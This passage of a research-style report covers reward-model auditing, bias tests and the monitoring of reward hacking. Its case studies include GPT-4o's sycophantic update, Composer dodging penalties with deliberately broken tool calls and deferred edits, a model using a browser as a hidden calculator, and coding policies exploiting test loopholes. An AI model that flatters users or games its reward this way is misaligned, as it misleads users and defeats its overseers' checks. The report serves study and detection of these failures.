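| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 5% | 5% |
| All answers that the judge passes | 58.55% | 58.30% |

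The new version is 2 points better, but its score is 0.25 points lower. More data makes a wrong conclusion more likely. With 1,000 tasks per version, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so a careful team would draw no conclusion. With a million tasks per version, the standard error is about 0.07 points, and the team would be wrongly confident that the new version is worse.

Language models tend to rate their own outputs more highly, so replacing the model behind a product could easily cause such an error. The anchors that Li uses to detect changes in a judge would not reveal it, since they are all old outputs. Schultzberg solves this by having people label answers from both versions, which shows how accurate the judge is on each. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points between versions, then when the measured loss is 0.25 points,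 the true change could be anything from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

An A/B test has the same weakness if an automated judge scores the live conversations. The audit has to measure something that does not depend on the judge, such as whether the customer came back with the same problem or, for a coding model, what programmers did with its suggestions.

### Evidence from headlines and customer support

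Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on random groups of readers. After excluding tests with faulty randomisation or too few readers, Schultzberg used one pair of headlines from each of 183 tests. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The outcome was how often readers clicked.

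Both measurements were fairly precise, but the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks, even after correction for noise. The calculated shipping threshold was a gain of 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so the rule sent every headline to an A/B test.

The result shows that a precise evaluation can be nearly useless for predicting an outcome, and that the rule then relies on testing instead. It is weak evidence about evaluations in general, because the judge rated clarity, and a clear headline may give readers less reason to click. The experiments also covered ten kinds of headline change with at most 27 examples of each, too few to tell whether the ratings predicted clicks for any one kind. Nothing shipped, so the data could not test the audits.

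The best evidence on the other side comes from Nubank, a digital bank. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, compared eleven versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Versions that failed fewer offline checks had more satisfied customers. The two with the lowest failure rates, 20 to 25 points below the original's, also raised satisfaction the most, by 37 points on a scale based on whether customers would recommend the service. A version that barely improved on the offline checks brought almost no gain in satisfaction. Gupta and colleagues conclude that good offline evaluation reduces the need for expensive online experiments.

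The relationship is strong and comes from a real product, so a ship-or-test rule might have worked well there. But many of the eleven versions built on earlier ones, so they are not independent tests. The relationship also seems to differ between agents. An agent for overdue debts raised satisfaction by 40 points while its evaluation failures fell by only 3.5. For an agent that handled credit limits, failures on two of the checks fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5.

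Pooling such different products can be misleading. Schultzberg constructs an example with two kinds of change, where the evaluation predicts nothing within either kind but explains 81% of the variation when a team combines them, because one kind has higher average effects on both measures. According to Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a team can use past data to partly check whether a model's output is a valid substitute for human responses, but can never prove that it will be valid for a kind of change the team has not tried. Nubank could observe the relationship because it ran A/B tests on the versions it released. If it stopped testing, it would need random audits to know whether the relationship still held.

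### Cost, delay and risk to users

Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* argues that releasing a harmful change can cost much more than testing it. This is its reply to the common objection that audits bring back the expense offline evaluation was supposed to remove. Spotify's teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent damage to secondary measures, such as crash rates or session length, and offline evaluation had flagged none of these problems. The figure covers all experiments, so the rate among changes with very high evaluation scores could be lower. Still, the rollbacks suggest that audits should measure more than the outcome the team is trying to improve.

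Auditing a shipped change also does not have to delay its release. Most users get the new version immediately, while a small random group keeps the old one for comparison. The audit exposes no user to a change that would otherwise have been held back. Unaudited changes carry more risk, because the rule limits the probability of harm but not its size. A team can reduce this risk by releasing changes in stages, as Nubank does, starting with 1% to 5% of users.

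The objection is much stronger when an audit means reversing a decision about a person. The hypothetical lender turned away 325 people in group B, 40 of whom would have repaid. To estimate how many would have repaid, it could lend to a random fifth of the 325. On average, 8 of these 65 borrowers would repay and 57 would default, which would cost the lender money and can harm the borrowers. The lender would then estimate the group's true-positive rate at about 80%, with a 95% range of roughly 72% to 91%. Smaller loans would reduce the cost, but people might repay them at a different rate.

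In medicine, a prediction can change the outcome. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) notes that clinicians who trust a model follow up more often with patients it rates as high-risk. If this care prevents a complication, a correct warning looks like a false one. Withholding the warning for a random group of patients would separate the model's accuracy from the effect of the extra care, but a hospital might reasonably refuse. Some outcomes are impossible to obtain. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. Experts can only give their judgement of what would have happened.

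Delay is a weakness even where audits are harmless. The support team waits a week for each outcome, but a lender may wait years. The lender could use early missed payments to predict defaults, but that prediction is another score whose link to the outcome can change, so the lender would still need to follow some loans to the end. While it waits for those results, the audits protect future applicants more than current ones.

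The measured outcome may itself be a proxy. A customer who gives up in frustration and never calls again counts as a success for the support agent. Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by transferring difficult cases to humans, which lowers the share of problems it solves alone. In health data, the cost of a patient's care sometimes stands in for the patient's need. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives this as an example of a label that can be biased. A model that repeated the bias would pass an audit that used cost as the outcome.

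Defenders of audits can reply that a small random sample makes better measurements practical. A hospital that could not ask doctors to assess the needs of a million patients could ask them to assess 300 chosen at random. A support team could call 100 customers a month and ask whether their problem was solved.

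## The case for testing the reward model directly

Random audits find a misleading reward only after the system has acted on it. Advocates of direct testing would rather examine the reward model itself. It will score any answer submitted to it, so auditors can run controlled experiments before anyone uses it to train a policy. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy argue in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) that developers could then fix problems earlier. The tests need no users or outcome data, and they can be cheap. For *RATE* (2024), Reber, Richardson and colleagues spent about $60 to have a language model rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

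### Changing one feature at a time

The basic test holds the task fixed, changes one feature of the answer, and measures the change in score:

bias = average of (score with the feature − score without it)

Subtracting the reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt cancels out the arbitrary constant in that prompt's scores. The answers can differ in a feature of style, such as length, or in a group attribute, such as the race of a person in a picture. OpenAI used a related comparison, of outputs with and without creature words, to investigate its models' mentions of goblins.

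*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how five reward models treat uncertainty. In each pair of answers, one began "The answer is" and the other began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". If the answer is wrong, a good reward model should prefer the hedged version, but all five preferred the confident one. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

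Auditors can easily add hedging with a template, but to change features such as politeness or complexity, they usually ask a language model to rewrite the answer, and it may change other things too. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asking GPT-4o to make them begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for evidence that the reward model penalizes opening vowels.

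The proposed solution is to rewrite the rewrite. The second rewrite of that review began with a vowel again but had no typos, and it scored −5.6, the same as the first. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. This works if the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions and if their effect on the score does not depend on the feature being tested. With this method, length affected the scores of several leading reward models much less than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested.

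### Comparing versions on a frozen test set

An auditor can track a reward model over time by saving the prompts with the original and rewritten answers, then scoring them again at every retraining. The rewrites need to stay the same because a new rewriting model could change the result by itself.

Subtracting one score from another removes the arbitrary zero point but not the scale. Suppose the bias towards a feature is 0.5 in one version of the model and 1.0 in the next, but the standard deviation of the scores also rises from 1 to 2. The raw bias has doubled, but the standardised difference, or Cohen's d, is 0.5 both times. The auditor can also compare ranks, for instance by measuring the share of pairs in which the answer with the feature scores higher. Neither measure changes if a retrained model merely spreads its scores more widely.

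The auditor should still record the scale of the rewards, because it affects the trained model under the usual penalty on distance from the starting model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against the claim in *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) that reward models with the same rankings lead to the same trained model. If β is the weight of the penalty and a feature adds r to the reward, ideal training multiplies the odds of the answer with the feature by e^(r/β). With β = 0.5, a raw bias of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a bias of 1.0 multiplies them by 7.4. The second version would exaggerate the feature far more unless the developer rescaled the rewards or raised β.

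Repeating the test after a correction can show that the correction went too far. Fein and colleagues measured how often reward models chose a correct answer to a mathematics question over a wrong one, using correct answers of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. An older model did better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, did worse because they penalised long answers even when the short alternative was wrong. An auditor who checked only for a preference for length would have missed this bias against long answers.

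A developer may also build the next version on a different language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten reward models to rank words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The standardised differences were 0.40 to 0.43. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained their own reward models on identical preference data, so the new version needs testing even if the preference data have not changed.

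### Three audits of bias between groups

A chatbot's bias may come from pretraining, the reward model or later training. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, therefore tested reward models separately. They compared eight academic fields, which stood in for the people who work in them. For each field, they took 2,000 papers, turned each title into a request for an abstract, and had eight reward models score the real abstract. They assumed that the abstracts were equally good, so a fair model should give every field the same average score.

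None did. The table lists the models by their accuracy rank on RewardBench, a public test of how often reward models prefer the better answer. The third column is the largest gap between two fields as a share of the absolute value of the model's average score. The last column, calculated from the paper's F-statistics, is the share of all variation in scores that the field explains.

| Reward model | Accuracy rank | Largest gap | Variation explained by field |
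|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1 | 12% | 16% |
| ArmoRM | 2 | 10% | 3% |
| GRM | 8 | 82% | 6% |
| FsfairX | 12 | 112% | 9% |
| Eurus | 16 | 40% | 6% |
| Tulu 2.5 | 19 | 263% | 14% |
| RM-Mistral | 22 | 111% | 11% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 23 | 87% | 18% |

Song and colleagues conclude from the gaps that the best reward models are also the fairer ones. But the size of these gaps depends on each model's arbitrary zero point. If two fields average 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the mean. Adding 10 to every score leaves every preference between answers unchanged but reduces the gap to 9%. The last column does not have this problem, and the most accurate model is the second worst in it. Among the other seven, the more accurate models tend to be less affected by the field.

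A more basic weakness is that the audit used different prompts for each field, so the gaps between fields could come entirely from the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. These constants would matter mainly if a company compared raw scores across prompts, for example to discard low-scoring training data.

Elle avoided this by using the same questions for every group. The audit compared seven reward models with the answers that 60 groups of Americans gave to 493 survey questions. For each question, Elle converted the scores of the possible answers into percentages and measured how close these were to each group's answers. The models differed considerably in how closely they matched people's opinions overall, but they tended to favour the same groups. The average correlation between their rankings of the groups was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.91 for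 income groups but only 0.05 for citizenship.

The reward models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group hardly helped, and most models matched the group better without the instruction. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer models may favour other groups.

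Elle's tests for stereotypes are further evidence that accuracy does not guarantee fairness. The model UltraRM was among the best at choosing the correct answer on one test, but on another it consistently preferred stereotyped statements about every group. Fein and colleagues found something similar for flattery. The top-ranked model on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, agreed with users' wrong suggestions on 31% of questions that it could otherwise answer correctly, compared with 24% for a lower-ranked model from the same developer.

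In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited reward models that guide image generators. They used sets of matched images that differed mainly in a person's race or gender, and standardised the scores to compare models. Two of the models, HPS and ImageReward, ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest. They still ranked White people highest for negative prompts such as "dishonest", so the ranking did not simply reflect favourable stereotypes. The reward models also generally scored men higher in occupations where most workers are men, and women higher where most are women.

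The researchers then used the scores to change images. An image generator starts from random noise, and their method adjusts that noise step by step to raise the score, without changing the generator. They began with images of people of different races and a prompt that mentioned no race, such as "a photo of a doctor". After optimisation with HPS, an automated classifier labelled 89.2% of the images of non-White people as White. The figures were 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits its caption. Images of White people almost always stayed White.

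A third reward model, PickScore, made images more sexual, raising the share that a classifier marked as unsafe for work by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. These experiments are stronger evidence of harm than a gap in scores, because they show the scores changing what people would see. However, they did not involve training a generator, and the race classifier was itself built on CLIP, so its errors may not be independent of the models under test.

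### Searching for features nobody suspected

All these tests require an auditor to suspect a feature first. Testing every possible answer avoids this requirement. An earlier study, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), used ten reward models to score every one-token answer to the "greatest thing ever" prompt. A token is a word or piece of a word, and each model's vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. References to some identity groups, including Black people and Jews, received low scores, possibly because training against harmful content had led the models to penalize the words themselves. Longer answers have too many possible combinations to test exhaustively.

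Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy instead automated the guessing:

1. **Propose.** A language model reads sample answers with their rewards and suggests features that might raise the score.
2. **Test.** Another model rewrites answers with and without each feature. The search looks for features that the reward model likes but a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dislikes.
3. **Refine.** A language model suggests variations of the best candidates, and the cycle repeats.
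4. **Confirm.** Three different rewriting models produce new pairs to check the survivors.

The researchers applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, the same RewardBench 2 leader. Of 17 final candidates, 10 held up on unseen prompts. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words on political questions. The search began with the mistaken idea that the model liked typos and found the spacing preference by trying variations. The researchers also confirmed a more worrying preference for invented details about events that never happened. These details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred them in only 16% of pairs.

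The search produced candidates in only 7 of 20 topics, so it probably missed some biases. In a test with planted biases, it worked best when some sample answers had the relevant feature and others lacked it. The search would also reject any bias that the judge shared. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a benchmark of human preferences and recovered known patterns involving length, formatting and refusals. It found nothing in one part of the data, which could mean that no pattern existed there or that the search could not express it.

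Developers can use discovered features to repair a reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six suspicious features from only 50 pairs of answers. Fine-tuning three reward models to resist such features improved their results on two bias benchmarks. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts only the last layer of a reward model and chooses the adjustments for each new dataset. It raised the average results of five reward models on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points.

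### Answers that the test set does not contain

Better results on a fixed benchmark do not prove that a repair worked, because real answers vary in many features at once. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty on length. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. One likely reason is that hedging makes answers longer, so the penalty discouraged it.

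They also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful repair from one that moved the bias elsewhere or removed something useful, even if the auditor knows the real quality of every answer in the set. In the proof, they hold the reward model, the repair and the test set fixed and vary only the policy at the start of training. The test results are identical, but training can end in any of the three outcomes. They surveyed 30 published studies of repairs, and none reported enough evidence to rule out the two bad outcomes.

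A policy may also take a long time to find a weakness. In experiments with planted biases, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that exploitation began anywhere between training steps 68 and 478. Policies tended to find a bias sooner if the biased behaviour often accompanied good work. An auditor who examined only early outputs would miss exploitation that began later.

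An auditor can use the reward model's scores to select some of the test answers. A fixed policy writes 64 answers to each prompt, and the auditor keeps the one with the highest score and checks how these winners differ from typical answers. Lamparth and colleagues used this kind of selection to examine a published correction for length. Across all prompts, the correction had reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, where the selection takes place, all four leading reward models now tended to give shorter answers higher scores, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction.

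Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different policies and tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. An auditor could add the winning answers to the test set at each retraining and keep the original pairs for comparing versions. These checks still can't rule out a shift to a feature that nobody measures.

Direct tests can also give false alarms about behaviour that a policy will never learn. A reward model's bias towards triple spaces has no effect if the policy never writes them, since training can reinforce only what the policy produces. Selection helps here too, because it shows which biases affect the answers a policy writes, so developers can fix those first.

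## Whether monitors notice a reward that misleads slowly

Supporters of statistical alarms and continuous monitors expect software to detect when a policy begins to earn reward for the wrong reasons. Supporters of random audits and direct tests doubt this, because a misleading reward looks like progress on a dashboard. Researchers have studied the problem in controlled experiments, and OpenAI and Cursor have published accounts of misleading rewards in their own products.

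### Rising reward, falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the labels. Then they optimised policies against the proxies and measured the results with the gold model.

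At first both scores rose. With more optimisation, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score peaked and fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation. In one set of experiments, the policy wrote n answers and the proxy picked the best. The gold score then followed the formula

gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model. α is the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that rate. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold gain peaks at 1.0 when the proxy picks from about 150 answers, and falls to 0.75 when it picks from about 22,000. The formula for reinforcement learning replaces the d inside the brackets with its logarithm.

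Reward models trained on more comparisons showed less over-optimisation. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that the standard training dashboard shows only reward and KL divergence, so developers cannot see the decline without a separate evaluation. It adds that they often skip this evaluation or run it only at the end of training.

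Some newer methods train a policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula for overoptimization also fits these methods, so they are still prone to it.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the permitted KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments.

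The divergence that the data can support grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons, so each additional unit requires about 2.7 times as many. A system that keeps training against the same reward model will therefore eventually diverge further than its data can support, unless something keeps the policy near its starting point.

Quality can level off rather than collapse when a reward slowly becomes misleading. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models with a standard KL penalty. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. In one run, the gold reward was flat from step 370 of 600 onward, while the proxy reward kept rising.

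The average stayed flat despite some serious failures. One proxy rewarded confident details. Policies trained against it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97–100% of test questions, compared with 83–95% before reinforcement learning. Another proxy rewarded displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. The two kinds of policy trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

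A plateau is also harder to detect than a fall. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a computing platform that stops a training run when an independent evaluation score falls twice in a row. This rule caught 99% of the runs with reward hacking, and 98% of the runs it stopped involved reward hacking. A rule based on a plateau in the training loss caught only 38%.

The comparison supports using a measurement independent of the reward, but the simulation makes detection easy because it defines a hacking run as one whose evaluation score peaks and then falls, which is the pattern the rule detects. If the score levelled off, as the gold reward did in the experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues, the rule would respond only to noise.

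### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

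Before launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests required for deployment measured it. The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the model.

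The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the problem was clear from usage data, internal signals and user feedback. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy tests to its deployment process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

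The A/B test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. A user who enjoys flattery can improve all of these measures. OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledges that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. A random audit would have needed to measure a different outcome, such as whether users still thought the advice was good a month later.

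### Goblins in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

The goblin case developed much more slowly. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked staff to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

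When GPT-5.4 appeared in March 2026, users and staff noticed a larger increase in goblin mentions. This time the investigators broke the figures down by the personality users had selected for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The investigators then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had no effect on the score, the expected share would be about half.

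OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread beyond it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. Developers also reuse some of a model's outputs as training examples, which can reinforce a habit or pass it on. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

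OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction there to suppress the habit.

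A 175% rise in the use of "goblin" would have set off almost any alarm on that word, but nobody had a reason to set one. An operator could monitor every word, but each new model probably changes the frequency of thousands of them, mostly harmlessly, so someone would still have to decide which changes mattered.

### Avoided failures in Composer

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns from users while deployed, as the company's Tab model does. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after automated evaluations. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, code edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's project, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

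The policy also found two ways to avoid negative rewards. One involved the tool calls Composer makes, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so the policy learned to avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task.

Suppose a dashboard tracks an agent's average reward, where success earns 1 and failure earns −1. The agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks, which are 70% of the total, and at 20% of hard ones. Its average reward is 0.38, and it completes 69% of all tasks. If it now makes a broken call on every hard task and training discards those examples, the average reward rises to 0.80, but the agent completes only 63% of tasks. A chart of the share of discarded examples would reveal the problem immediately.

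Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking them. The share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor's team noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise editing. The team fixed the earlier problem with broken tool calls by counting them as negative examples.

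Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users will complain if they can't get what they need done. This is plausible for an agent that avoids editing code, but less convincing for flattery, since the users who tried the new GPT-4o seemed to like it.

### What the incidents have in common

| Case | What moved | Who or what noticed | How long it took | What fixed it |
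|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Flattery increased | A few testers sensed a problem before launch; usage data and user feedback confirmed it afterwards | About two days after the full rollout | New instructions, then the previous version |
| Goblins | Creature words became more common over several models | Users and staff | About four months from the first count to the cause | Removing the reward and filtering data; an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex |
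| Composer's broken tool calls | The agent avoided tasks it was likely to fail | Not reported | Not reported | Counting broken calls as negative examples |
| Composer's deferred edits | The share of responses with edits fell | Monitoring | Not reported | Changing the reward |

The deferred edits are good evidence for monitoring behaviour separately from the reward, because the share of responses with edits could fall while the reward held steady or rose. However, this fall was easy to notice. It was steep, and the metric was an obvious one to watch because editing code is Composer's main job. The case is therefore weak evidence that Cursor would have noticed a decline of 1% a month.

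In the two OpenAI cases, the automated checks before launch missed the problem and people sensed it first. The GPT-4o tests didn't measure sycophancy, and the goblin habit was too odd for anyone to have planned a test for it. Monitoring after the launch of GPT-4o worked quickly, but by then the update had reached all of ChatGPT. The goblin habit was the only one of these problems known to have built up over months, and it took by far the longest to explain. It was also mostly harmless, which may be why the first warning led to little action. A more dangerous habit that grew the same way might have received more attention in November.

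### Monitors that search for unknown problems

Automated monitoring has improved since these incidents, and some newer methods do not need a list of behaviours to count. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one task, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a software interface. Cursor found these workarounds with what it calls "agentic monitoring tools", but it does not say how many others the tools may have missed.

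OpenAI has a method for finding problems before a model is launched. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. Other models then check the replacements for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that this would have revealed a new form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. The model was using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

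Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well simulated deployment forecasts the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and a comparison was possible, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were correct 54% of the time.

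The forecasts had some large errors. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming nothing would change. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues audited conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that includes the spread of the goblins, but the only new misalignment they identified was calculator hacking. They were searching for misaligned behaviour, and a fondness for goblins may not have qualified. Even a search for unknown problems depends on what its designers tell the judge to treat as a problem.

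Users' reactions can also guide the search. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had language models examine conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. The method found problems that some users had apparently not noticed. But it would probably be less useful for detecting flattery, which can leave users happier.

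More capable models did better at this task. GPT-5 outperformed two older OpenAI models, o3 and o1. Monitors may therefore be more capable now than the failure to catch GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 suggests.

### Forecasting reward hacking before it is visible

An alarm would be more useful if it went off before the policy began to exploit its reward. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tried to develop such a warning, which they call PRIME. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming-contest problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three known loopholes. One let a program return an object that counts as equal to anything, and so match every correct answer. The researchers kept a complete set of tests out of training and used it to measure whether the programs worked.

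The pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 86%. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of the model's solutions were hacks, meaning they scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same collection of hacked solutions and asked three questions about each:

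1. Does the solution solve the task?
2. Would a limited set of tests accept it?
3. Is there a specific way in which it could pass such tests without solving the task?

Two other language models graded each answer from 0 to 5 on how clearly it addressed its question. The PRIME score is the share of solutions whose three answers all received at least a 4. It measures whether the model can recognise and explain a hack, not whether it commits one.

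The PRIME score gave a warning near step 124, when it passed 0.35. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% at two checks in a row, began about 40 steps later, near step 164. The score also helped predict hacking from checkpoints where the hack rate was still below 5%. Those with high PRIME scores reached an average hack rate of 37% within 20 steps, compared with 5% for those with low scores.

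Correcting the reward nearly stopped the hacking but did not remove the underlying ability. When the researchers based the reward on the complete tests, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps they brought back the faulty reward, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps. An operator who watched only the hack rate would have thought the model was back to normal.

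The experiment is encouraging, but its conditions were very different from those of a deployed system. It covers only coding, with loopholes the researchers already knew about. The questions require examples of hacked solutions, which an operator would not have for an unknown loophole. The researchers also chose the 0.35 threshold to describe their results, although they say nearby values give the same ordering. A threshold might not transfer between models. A version of Llama 3 had a higher final PRIME score than the main model (0.82 against 0.78) but a lower hack rate (48% against 65%).

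Performance on the complete tests peaked near step 100, so an operator who regularly ran them on a random sample of solutions might have noticed the decline at about the same time as the PRIME alarm. PRIME may add little where true outcomes are quick and easy to measure, as they are here. It would be more useful where outcomes take months to arrive, but nobody has yet shown that it works there.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

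Published incidents cannot show how often monitors fail, because a misleading reward that nobody notices never becomes a case study. Measuring the failure rate requires planting misleading changes. One team at a company could add a small bias to a test system's reward, such as a bonus for agreeing with the user, and increase it slowly. A second team, unaware of the bias, would run its normal monitors. Meanwhile, the company would audit real outcomes at random, and it would include some systems with no planted bias to measure false alarms.

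Such a trial could be fairly small. With 20 planted changes, a monitor that detects such changes half the time would have a 2% chance of catching 15 or more, while one that detects them 90% of the time would have a 99% chance. The changes should include some that users enjoy and some that build up over several versions of a model, since OpenAI's checks missed those kinds. The company would also need volunteers who agree to use a system that might be biased.

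OpenAI could run a simpler test by applying current monitors to its records of conversations from the GPT-4o and goblin incidents, if it still has them. The monitors' instructions should not mention flattery or creatures. If a monitor was trained after the incidents became public, its training data may include accounts of them, which would make the test too easy, but an older monitor would be less capable.

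If general-purpose monitors caught most of the planted changes before the audits did, operators could reserve audits mainly for rare or severe failures. If the monitors caught only the kinds of change someone had thought to list, operators would need regular audits to find the others.

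## Whether meeting a fairness threshold reduces the harm

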